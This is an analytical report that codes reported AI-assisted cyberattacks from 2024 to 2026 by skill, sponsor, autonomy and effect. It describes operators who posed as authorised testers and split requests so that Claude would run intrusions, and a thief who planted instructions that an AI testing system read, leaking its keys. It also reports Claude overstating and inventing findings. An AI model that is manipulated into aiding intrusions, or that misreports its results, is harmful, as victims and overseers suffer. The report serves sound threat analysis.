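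Shared victims, dates, servers or registration details are much better grounds for merging two rows than a shared tool name. Google described attackers using Cairn against the American aerospace sector, Zorz wrote of Chinese-speaking attackers who used it, and Snorre found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably malicious. These reports may overlap, but Cairn is available to anyone, so the name alone doesn't show that they do. Snorre also found a considerable number of panels that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, so the presence of Cairn doesn't even establish that there was an attack.

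When it is unclear whether two rows describe the same operation, it is best to keep both, mark them as possible duplicates and report the number of operations as a range. Thirty rows with four such pairs represent between 26 and 30 operations. If a trend appears at one end of the range and disappears at the other, the data can't support it.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's June 2026 study covers the largest published set of AI misuse cases that one team has scored by one method. For each of the 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. They then gave each account a single score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES).

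ARiES adds up scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account scores 0 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them with equal weights and rescaling gives 50 out of 100.

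Guru and colleagues want an ARiES score to measure how worrying a case is. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who accidentally makes a working exploit that could spread by itself. The user means no harm, but Anthropic would still want its investigators to look. Another is someone who has used Claude to write working malware but has no known victim yet, which is when an investigator would like to find out. Because ARiES adds its component scores, a high total does not mean an attack is likely to succeed.

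Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools, nearly always malware, and 84.4% wanted help avoiding detection. Far fewer used it inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average ARiES score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well.

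The common signs of a serious attacker were poor predictors of the score by comparison. The median account used 16 techniques, and the number of techniques correlated with the score at only r = 0.27 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The Chinese campaign that scored 100 used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Whether people used Claude through the chat window, the programming interface or the coding agent made no measurable difference.

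Technical skill was nearly as uninformative. Because skill is part of the score, Guru and colleagues compared it with the rest of the score and found a correlation of r = 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% (r²) of the variation in the rest. Removing skill from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the others.

This is good evidence that a forecaster can't infer an operator's skill from how dangerous their use of AI is. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, though, because the study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. If investigators look hard at accounts that seem skilled or do something alarming, the unskilled accounts in the sample will be unusually alarming, and skill will appear less closely related to danger than it is among attackers in general.

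The result for lateral movement needs similar caution, because Guru and colleagues say this activity carries one of the highest risk weights in their scoring. If that weight feeds into an account's total, part of the ten-point difference comes from the scoring method itself. Lateral movement is still a sensible marker, because it means somebody is probably already inside a network, but the size of the difference is not independent proof.

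In the most quoted finding, the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, but the mix shifted towards work inside networks. Automated data theft and searches of compromised systems for user accounts became more common, while tool development and phishing declined. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk scores.

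A score like this is useful for comparing Claude users with each other, because Anthropic's staff can see the requests and apply one method to hundreds of accounts, which nobody outside can do. But they also wrote the summaries, chose the weights and decided which accounts had enough detail to score, and they anonymised the results, so outsiders can't rescore the cases to check them. A score of 60 on ARiES also has no equivalent in Google's stages.

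The published results also don't separate state operators from everyone else. Guru and colleagues say that more low- and mid-skill actors used Claude for live operations in the second half of the year, which points towards amateurs, but they give no figure for it. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% could have come mostly from amateurs, mostly from state operators, or equally from both.

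## Cases run by amateurs and criminals

A comparison of amateurs with states therefore has to rest on individual cases. Investigators have not established state backing in any of the cases in this section. Some of the people behind them had little technical skill, while others had a record of stealing company data on a large scale.

### Criminal chatbots, home-made ransomware and a month of extortion

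Criminal chatbots such as Xanthorox get no row on the coding sheet, because they are tools for sale and the sheet records operations.

The earliest novice case on the sheet comes from Anthropic's August 2025 report. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic*, the report warned that AI enables people with little technical skill to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The case is recorded as low skill and level 2, with the sponsor and effect unknown.

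In the same report, Anthropic (2025) described a data-extortion campaign by a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, inside victims' networks. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for actors who misuse AI.) OODA Loop reported at least 17 victims within one month, including healthcare organisations, emergency services and government entities.

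Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, discussed GTG-2002 in an interview that OODA Loop quotes. He said that a sophisticated actor could now do alone what used to take a team, with Claude "executing the operation end-to-end". His claim is about a skilled person's output, so the sheet should list the operator's skill as middle or high, above that of the amateur ransomware developer.

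### Firewalls, a zero-day and a six-hour theft

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. A firewall controls which traffic may enter a network, so an attacker who controls one is well placed to get further into that network. Amazon's threat intelligence team attributed the attacks to a Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability, and found no association with any group with state resources, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*.

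Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) describes basic break-ins in which the attacker looked for firewalls with weak passwords, no second login step and management pages open to the internet. Commercial AI tools let the attacker do this worldwide, but the attacker had little success against well-defended networks. The figure of more than 600 counts devices, and one organisation may own several. Getting into a firewall is also only the start of an intrusion.

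Google Threat Intelligence Group described the criminals behind the AI-built zero-day that Google announced in May as prominent, and said that several had joined forces to plan a mass attack. Their exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers, but it still required a valid username and password.

Google had high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the attackers had used Gemini. The evidence is stronger that AI helped write the exploit, because the script was full of tutorial-style explanations and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google also argued that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, in which the developer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rule. Conventional scanners look mainly for crashes and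 unsafe input. So it is plausible that AI found the flaw, but a skilled person could have found it and used a model only to write the script.

Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, so the effect is "none known". The coding sheet also needs a separate column for confidence in AI use. Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI, but a careless coder could enter this under attribution, which would suggest that Google knew who they were.

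Google's case of a six-hour credential theft also dates from the second quarter of 2026. CyberInsider reported that the attacker took over an organisation's cloud servers, then combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of predefined instructions for agents. It's hard to infer much about the attacker's skill from that, since they could be an expert who wrote the instructions or a beginner who copied them.

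### Anthropic's three campaigns of 2026

The French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14 and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases.

With Claude's help, the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and created administrator accounts on at least four sites. The hacktivist also broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and took about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, and published it on the dark web, where visitors could look up a political movement's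 associates by name. Few of the other cases did as much harm to individuals.

Anthropic presents GTG-50029 as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, but its published evidence is mostly about the campaign and less about what the hacktivist could do before. The hacktivist contaminated a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the intruder back. An experienced attacker would think of that, but a model might also have suggested it to a beginner who agreed. We can't tell which happened without the conversations with the model, so the hacktivist's skill stays "unknown".

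The criminals Anthropic calls GTG-50014 are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters. One of them, who used the name frkoo, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there. Most of frkoo's breaches that Anthropic confirmed began with these credentials or with others stolen from developers' accounts.

The affiliates often gave agents a general goal inside a victim's systems, such as retrieving customer data, and let them work out how the systems fitted together. Anthropic thinks the person directing the agents very often didn't understand those systems. After one affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, agents copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another case, a criminal went from one stolen token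 to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The number of victims depends on whether an analyst counts breached suppliers or their customers. One supplier breach exposed about 200 customer organisations and another exposed thousands, so the sheet should record both counts. It should also mark claims that come only from the thieves, because extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. The thieves said, for instance, that they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

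GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking thief, broke into hotel-booking and financial platforms and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data taken from one victim. The thief then turned to AI companies, planting instructions where one vendor's automated testing system would read them. The system revealed its access keys, which the thief used to continue the attacks. The thief then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with similar methods.

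The thief's main goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model. The thief tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. The sheet therefore has both a theft with at least two victims and a failure to reach the model. Recording only the effect would miss that failure, so it helps to note the attacker's goal whenever investigators know it.

### PaperCut and the first fully automated attack

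PaperCut is print-management software that many schools and businesses run on their own servers. Its maker published a warning about security flaws on 27 August 2026. Four days later, a likely Russian-speaking attacker set AI agents to exploit them, starting from an empty workspace. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through decoy systems across the internet, reconstructed the campaign. The agents compared the software before and after the fix, developed an attack and tried it in a practice network. Just under four hours after starting, they had broken into a real server in Australia.

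The full campaign began the next morning, with 11 organisations breached in the first 26 seconds. It reached at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Most of these break-ins gave the attacker much less than the likely headline totals suggest. GreyNoise recorded stolen credentials for 280 of the 440 servers, deeper system secrets for 147, and full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The attacker had not yet followed up every break-in when GreyNoise last looked, so the 12 may have grown since.

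Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* shows the project from the attacker's side, using files that its researchers found in a publicly accessible folder. The agents had kept notes on what they had finished, what had failed and what to try next. One summary sorted 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 of them, the attack seemed to run but the expected result never appeared. The software then retried failures in batches, for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint concluded that AI had mainly saved labour and that the underlying techniques were familiar.

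Those notes are as close as outsiders have come to watching such a campaign, but they don't show how skilled the attacker was. They record that the user interrupted a long scan and that a sensible plan to make it faster followed, but either the user or the model could have come up with the plan. The attacker also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they hit victims in several of those countries anyway. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep four of the countries out of new target lists, which suggests that somebody noticed.

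GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to use the access or pass it on to others, so the sponsor is "unknown". The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex program but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on OpenAI's own models could not stop them.

In November, Google reported exploit_agent, the system behind what it called the first fully automated attack. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attack differed from the zero-day in May because it was the first case Google had identified in which attackers automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break in.

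Nobody has publicly linked exploit_agent to a state. Google's researchers named neither a group nor a government, and Otto reported that their attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code. One comment is an instruction to put access keys in a configuration file instead of in a chat. It sounds like an AI coding assistant's instruction to its user, in which case it shows little more than the language the user was using. Another script deleted rival attackers' backdoors. Criminals competing for the same servers might do this, but a state service could have the same motive.

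Many similar efforts fail. Developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. These exploits show how many people are trying, not how many are succeeding.

### Novices and able criminals

| Case | Skill | Sponsor | AI level | Effect | Attribution |
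|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware developer, 2025 | Low | Unknown | 2 | Unknown | None |
| GTG-2002, 2025 | Middle or high | None | 5 | Theft, at least 17 organisations | Motive only |
| Firewall breaches, early 2026 | Low | None | At least 2 | Access, over 600 devices | Language and motive |
| AI-built zero-day, May 2026 | Middle or high | Criminal group | 2 | None known | Criminals, not named |
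| Six-hour theft, spring 2026 | Unknown | None | 5 | Theft, number of victims unknown | Motive only |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | Unknown | None | 5 | Theft, access at 14 or more organisations | Language and motive |
| GTG-50014, 2026 | Middle | Criminal group | 4 or 5 | Theft, from a few suppliers and thousands of their customers | Moderate |
| GTG-50020, 2026 | Middle or high | None | 5 | Theft, at least 2 organisations | Language and motive |
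| PaperCut, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 | Access at 395 organisations, full control at 12 | Language only |

Adding exploit_agent and the Cairn attackers, which are already on the sheet, makes eleven cases. Two of the operators were novices, four were able criminals, and the skill of the other five is unknown. Operator skill matters most in the seven 2026 campaigns where agents probably chained several stages together, but the evidence is good enough to judge it in only two. Both of those operators had a criminal track record. These cases don't yet include a confirmed example of a beginner running an autonomous hacking campaign, though the popular idea that a beginner now can may well be true.

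Sorting people into novices and experts also misses some of what AI does. The ShinyHunters affiliates knew how to find and sell stolen data but relied on agents to understand databases they had never seen. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work for which smaller gangs might once have needed a specialist. A gang can therefore become more capable without its members becoming more skilled.

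In most cases, ordinary weaknesses let the attackers in. The firewall attacker used weak passwords, and most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials. The PaperCut victims had not installed an existing fix, and some lost control of their networks through Windows flaws dating from 2021. Even the AI-built zero-day required a working login. Anthropic wrote that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The hacktivist's WordPress flaw was new but came from a familiar kind of mistake.

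AI helped more once the search for a way in had begun. It let one attacker test thousands of possible ways in, and it kept working on targets where the first attempt had failed. It helped less against networks without obvious gaps, as the firewall attacker found. A security filter run by the internet company Cloudflare also stopped the PaperCut agents at one site.

Careless mistakes in these cases are weak evidence that the attackers were amateurs. The PaperCut attacker left the project folder open, exploit_agent was on an exposed server, and frkoo revealed the address of one of the servers used in the thefts. Investigators know as much as they do about these campaigns partly because of such mistakes, and criminals who secure their servers are less likely to be recorded.

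## Cyber campaigns run by states

State operators appear in the public record before any of the criminals or amateurs on the sheet, but most of what they did with AI in the first year and a half was dull. The more interesting cases begin in mid-2025.

### Chatbots, then malware that calls a model

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-affiliated groups whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Two were Chinese, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. The Russian group, APT28, is part of military intelligence. It asked about satellite communications and radar and sought help with simple scripts. The North Korean group looked up foreign experts on North Korea and drafted text that could be used in phishing emails. The Iranian group sought code and phishing text. The Chinese groups translated technical papers, fixed bugs and researched companies and intelligence agencies.

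All five groups belong at level 1 or 2. OpenAI thought its models gave them only a limited advantage over the tools they already had, and Microsoft had not seen a significant attack that relied on a language model.

The disclosure counts against the idea that states were waiting for amateurs to show them what AI could do, but it doesn't prove that states came first. Microsoft already tracked these groups, and its search seems to have started from what it knew about them. Such a search will find state hackers and miss novices, who may well have been using chatbots at the same time.

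Google's January 2025 report covered many more groups but described much the same uses. Iranian groups used Gemini most, often to research defence organisations and write phishing material. Chinese groups sought help with scripts and with moving deeper into networks they had already entered. North Korean groups drafted cover letters, apparently for IT workers whom the regime places in foreign companies under false identities. Google saw little use by Russian groups and suggested that they might prefer Russian models or want to stay off Western platforms. Google concluded that Gemini made state hackers more productive without giving them new capabilities.

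A Russian group reached level 3 in July 2025, according to Ukraine's CERT-UA. Ukrainian officials received emails that seemed to come from a ministry, with malware attached that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. Malware normally contains its commands or fetches them from the attacker's server. LAMEHUG instead sent a written request to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned, which gathered information about the computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA linked the malware to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence.

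Fetching commands from a model can make malware harder to recognise, because the commands aren't in the file and their wording can vary. But it also gives defenders something new to look for, and the malware stops working if the company hosting the model cuts off access. LAMEHUG's commands were simple enough that its developers could have written them in advance, so its use of a model looks more like an experiment than an attempt to do something otherwise impossible.

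Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, included it in its November 2025 findings on AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google also described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection. In May 2026 it analysed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET had found. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and turns the reply into taps and swipes. Google's analysis doesn't connect PROMPTSPY to a state, so malware that calls a model is probably not limited to states.

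### GTG-1002 and the argument over it

GTG-1002, a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, raised the state record from level 3 to level 5. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

The operators chose the targets and told Claude they were a security company running authorised tests. They split the work into small requests that each looked innocent. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by value. MSSP Alert reported Anthropic's estimate that AI agents performed 80% to 90% of the campaign and that humans stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each hacking attempt. The humans approved the move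 from scanning to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of what to take.

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret because the AI's share depends on whether someone counts commands, hours or decisions. An agent may run hundreds of small commands while a person spends an hour thinking about one decision. The number of decision points is more informative, and it is why the sheet has GTG-1002 at level 5 and not 6.

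Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch. According to Anthropic, it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These mistakes are also a reason to think experienced operators got more out of 2025 models than beginners did, because beginners are less likely to notice false results.

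Several security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, meaning technical traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that let others look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers were getting results that nobody else could get from the models. Other critics suspected the report was marketing, since Anthropic also argued in it that defenders need AI.

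The complaint about evidence was fair, because without indicators of compromise outsiders couldn't test the attribution or judge how significant the few successful break-ins were. Anthropic also had to correct its account of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Later evidence has answered some of these doubts. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for several operations, including a Russian one, so it seems to have accepted the point in practice. Tentler's doubt is also weaker since October 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from a different Chinese campaign in which agents chose and ran the commands and an operator stepped in at decision points. This shows that the method works, but not that Anthropic described the 2025 case accurately. Anthropic has since softened its attribution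 to "suspected state-sponsored". It also seems to have renumbered the group GTG-10002, which belongs on the list of aliases.

The Chinese operation GTG-1002 was probably not the first at level 5. Anthropic reported the criminal campaign GTG-2002, which also reached level 5, in August 2025, weeks before it detected GTG-1002 in mid-September. The Chinese group may have started well before it was detected, but by the published dates the criminal campaign came first.

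### Ordinary state use in 2026

Most of the state groups Google described in 2026 were still using AI for research and coding help, sometimes on a very large scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on an application that probably manages a network of relay devices, which hackers use to hide where an attack comes from.

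Russia-linked hackers who attacked Ukrainian organisations padded their malware with harmless code that a model had written. One program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. This use of AI is level 2, because the model wrote the code before the attack began.

Only one state case in Google's May 2026 report was clearly more advanced. A suspected Chinese group used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents kept a record of the target's systems, switched between tools based on their own reasoning, and checked the weaknesses they found. Google described the search for weaknesses but no break-in, so the sheet lists the level as "4 or 5" and the effect as "unknown".

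Google's September findings were similar. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that wanted Gemini's help to design a testing framework that could observe a network and decide what to do next. Another was trying to build an automated pipeline for breaking in and for the work that follows. A Russia-based group experimented with AI in bots that searched Telegram channels for information that would interest the Russian authorities. Townsend listed a North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, that used AI at many stages of stealing cryptocurrency. The published details don't show any of these groups above level 3 in a live operation.

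Companies that don't make the models see the same mixture. According to Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), the Chinese group Earth Krahang used generative AI to rework a published exploit into a tool for scanning systems in bulk, and Earth Naga had a model write a program that loads a backdoor (hidden software for getting back in). Another actor deployed an agent that scanned a target's network, stole credentials and moved between machines on its own. States can still do a great deal of damage by compromising the right person. In a case from the same report, North Korean hackers took over one developer's account and slipped malware into a package with over 100 million weekly downloads.

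### GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operator

Anthropic published its most detailed case of misuse by a state operator in September 2026. It calls the attribution of the operator, GTG-20006, consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. One person involved was a Russian speaker who used the name JackPoterz.

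Agents did most of the routine work. They researched and registered web domains, set up the servers that sent phishing emails, and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer caught it, then staged it for use again. The human operators mainly refined the workflows.

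Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers, who have to write a new tool when the old one stops working. Anthropic thinks AI has, "at least in theory", shifted that burden back onto defenders. Security products that look for suspicious behaviour may still catch a program that AI agents have rewritten many times, because it still has to do the same things.

GTG-20006 stole mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies. It exported mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations. The people it targeted on WhatsApp included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

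Despite this automation, Anthropic doesn't rank GTG-20006 among the most autonomous operations. It cites the group as an example of attackers who had Claude run commands while a human made each targeting decision. It places the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the thief who attacked hotel-booking platforms and the French-speaking hacktivist at the most autonomous end of its range, where agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision. But GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with no human involved, so the sheet lists it as "4 or 5".

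On this evidence, the criminals delegated more work to AI than the spies did, which makes sense if one clumsy command can expose an operation that took months to prepare. The level of AI use is therefore a poor guide to severity. Anthropic notes that humans directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it reported.

The evidence for GTG-20006 is better than for GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators, and in July 2026 Microsoft had already described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests and infecting their devices, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

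### GTG-10007, amateurs or state operators?

GTG-10007, the Changsha group with two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its agents searched around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. They found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product, and the group confirmed these in its own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

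Much of this looks like state work. Members ran separate workstreams for intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments, research into flaws, malware and intelligence collection, with shared tools and records. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including from American military and government websites, and another program summarised it in the style of an intelligence report. This suggests a state operator because a criminal would struggle to sell summaries of public military doctrine.

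The rest of the evidence suggests that the group was not run by a state. Two members were students, one of them looking for a job. The group's hands-on intrusions all hit Chinese victims, and a state service seldom needs to break into a retailer in its own country. The group may have been building a portfolio to show employers, or practising where it expected to get away with it.

GTG-10007 may also have hoped to sell its work to the state later. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese contractor i-Soon, alleging that the company hacked some targets at the request of state agencies and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell the agencies what it had stolen. If GTG-10007 was working the same way, there may have been no government order to find, and the question of whether it was a state operation would have no correct answer until somebody bought the material.

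The sheet therefore lists GTG-10007's skill as "middle" and its sponsor as "unknown". The skill entry is a guess. One member had already interned at a security company, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the research the group could have done without Claude. Because the dataset is small, counting the group as a state operator would raise the states' share of the six cases in the trial of the 2027 question from one in six to one in three. So before believing any trend, an analyst should calculate it twice, once with the group counted as a state operator and once with it counted as a non-state one.

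### State groups take up ARTEX

In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released ARTEX on GitHub. ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which security testers attack a client's systems with permission. The user sets a goal and chooses a model, and a team of agents pursues the goal. Attackers had already used ARTEX against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions when Greig (2026) reported, in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, that a Chinese government-aligned group, Storm-0940, was using it too.

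ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' IT. Attackers could use credentials stolen from its backup service to reach the Microsoft 365 systems of customers who had installed the service. Microsoft linked the campaign to Storm-0940 because server addresses that ConnectWise had published matched ones from Microsoft's own investigations. The group had been breaking into government, defence, energy and other organisations since September. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

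Microsoft's largest figures mostly count attempts. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants", which are customers' separate areas of a cloud service, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. But nearly 98% of the activity was sign-in attempts refused because the account was locked, and Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed. It described lasting access at "many organizations" without giving a number, so the sheet should record "access, number unknown". Entering 2,250 victims would make this by far the largest state case, based mostly on failed logins.

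Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike describes as a Chinese espionage group, began using ARTEX on 17 October. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, using a single ARTEX controller. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had worked inside the networks of nine targets. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read).

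CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) is some of the best evidence on the sheet about what AI adds for a state group, because CrowdStrike had been tracking Vapor Panda before it started using AI. The group's techniques stayed familiar while its list of targets grew. The comparison is imperfect because the group may have received new orders or staff at the same time. CrowdStrike reports that the attackers ran ARTEX on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and on another commercial model. American AI companies would have seen little or nothing of the activity on DeepSeek's model.

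By late November, ARTEX had spread well beyond these two groups. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea. American agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine telecoms companies in 2024. The FBI has warned that both criminals and states use the tool. That same week, newspapers reported that attackers had allegedly used it against the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies, according to Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026). The article names no culprit, so the sheet lists that case's sponsor as unknown.

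Li announced on 8 October that the project would become closed source and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Other developers had already made copies, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version. Governments can do little about a tool like this once people have copied it.

An individual published the ARTEX scaffolding, and within about three months a government-aligned group was using it in a major supply-chain attack. This doesn't fit the idea that states develop techniques and everyone else copies them later. Established state groups saved themselves the work of building their own scaffolding, as the hacktivists and thieves in Anthropic's report had done with other public frameworks.

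The draft question for 2027 counts only operations that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI describe first, so it would have missed the Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda cases, which Microsoft and CrowdStrike published. Adding those two companies would make the answer a much better measure of state activity.

### How the state cases score

| Case | Skill | Sponsor | AI level | Effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
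| Five groups, February 2024 | High | Government | 1 or 2 | Unknown | Known groups |
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | High | Government | 3 | Unknown | Moderate |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Middle or high | Government, suspected | 5 | Access at a few of about 30 targets | High at first, later "suspected" |
| Hexstrike and Strix user, May 2026 | Unknown | Government, suspected | 4 or 5 | Unknown | Suspected Chinese |
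| GTG-20006, 2026 | High | Government | 4 or 5 | Theft, at least 8 organisations | Consistent with public reporting |
| GTG-10007, 2026 | Middle | Unknown | 5 | Theft or access, at least 3 organisations | Language and location |
| Storm-0940, autumn 2026 | High | Government, suspected | 4 or 5 | Access, number unknown | Shared server addresses |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | High | Government, suspected | 5 | Access at 9 of more than 200 targets | Known group |

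Each of the February 2024 groups would have its own row on the full sheet. The established groups are rated "high" skill based on what they did before they had AI, because their recent operations can't show how much of the skill is their own.

### What states did that others did not

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that state operators now differ from other attackers mainly in intent, not sophistication. The cases mostly support that, but analysts have to infer intent from whom the attackers targeted, how long they kept access, how well they hid and what they did with what they took.

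Target choice is the clearest difference between state and criminal campaigns. GTG-20006 went after people and companies connected with Ukraine's war effort, including through their hotel Wi-Fi. The PaperCut attacker hit whoever had not installed an update, and most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with whatever credentials the thieves could find. But a hacktivist with a political grudge also chooses targets carefully, as the campaign against European parties showed. And AI agents make it easy for states to try every possible target. Storm-0940's attempts on thousands of cloud customers would have looked much like a criminal campaign if Microsoft hadn't recognised the servers.

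Maintaining access to a network is a weaker sign of who is behind an attack than it used to be. GTG-20006 automatically registered its own devices with victims' accounts to keep its access, but the hacktivist corrupted a victim's backups for the same purpose, and the ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials that would survive a password change. How long an attacker stays may be a better sign. Townsend mentions a Chinese group, UNC6508, that spied on North American academic, medical and military research institutions for several years, while the criminal cases on the sheet lasted between a few hours and a few months. However, investigators caught most of the criminals early, and some might otherwise have stayed longer.

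States hid better in some cases and hardly tried in others. GTG-20006 tested its malware against security products and set up its WhatsApp thefts so that victims wouldn't notice anyone reading their messages. *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google found Chinese hackers running AI on the networks they breach, which helps them stay hidden. But ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity by default, and the ConnectWise campaign produced more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October alone. Storm-0940 evidently thought speed was worth the noise. The expectation that states will avoid loud autonomous tools has not held up well.

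Patience doesn't prove that a state is behind a campaign either. Zorz also described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. Chinese-speaking attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After installing an agent-run framework, they took control of the network's administrator accounts within three to four days. Kaspersky didn't link them to any known group.

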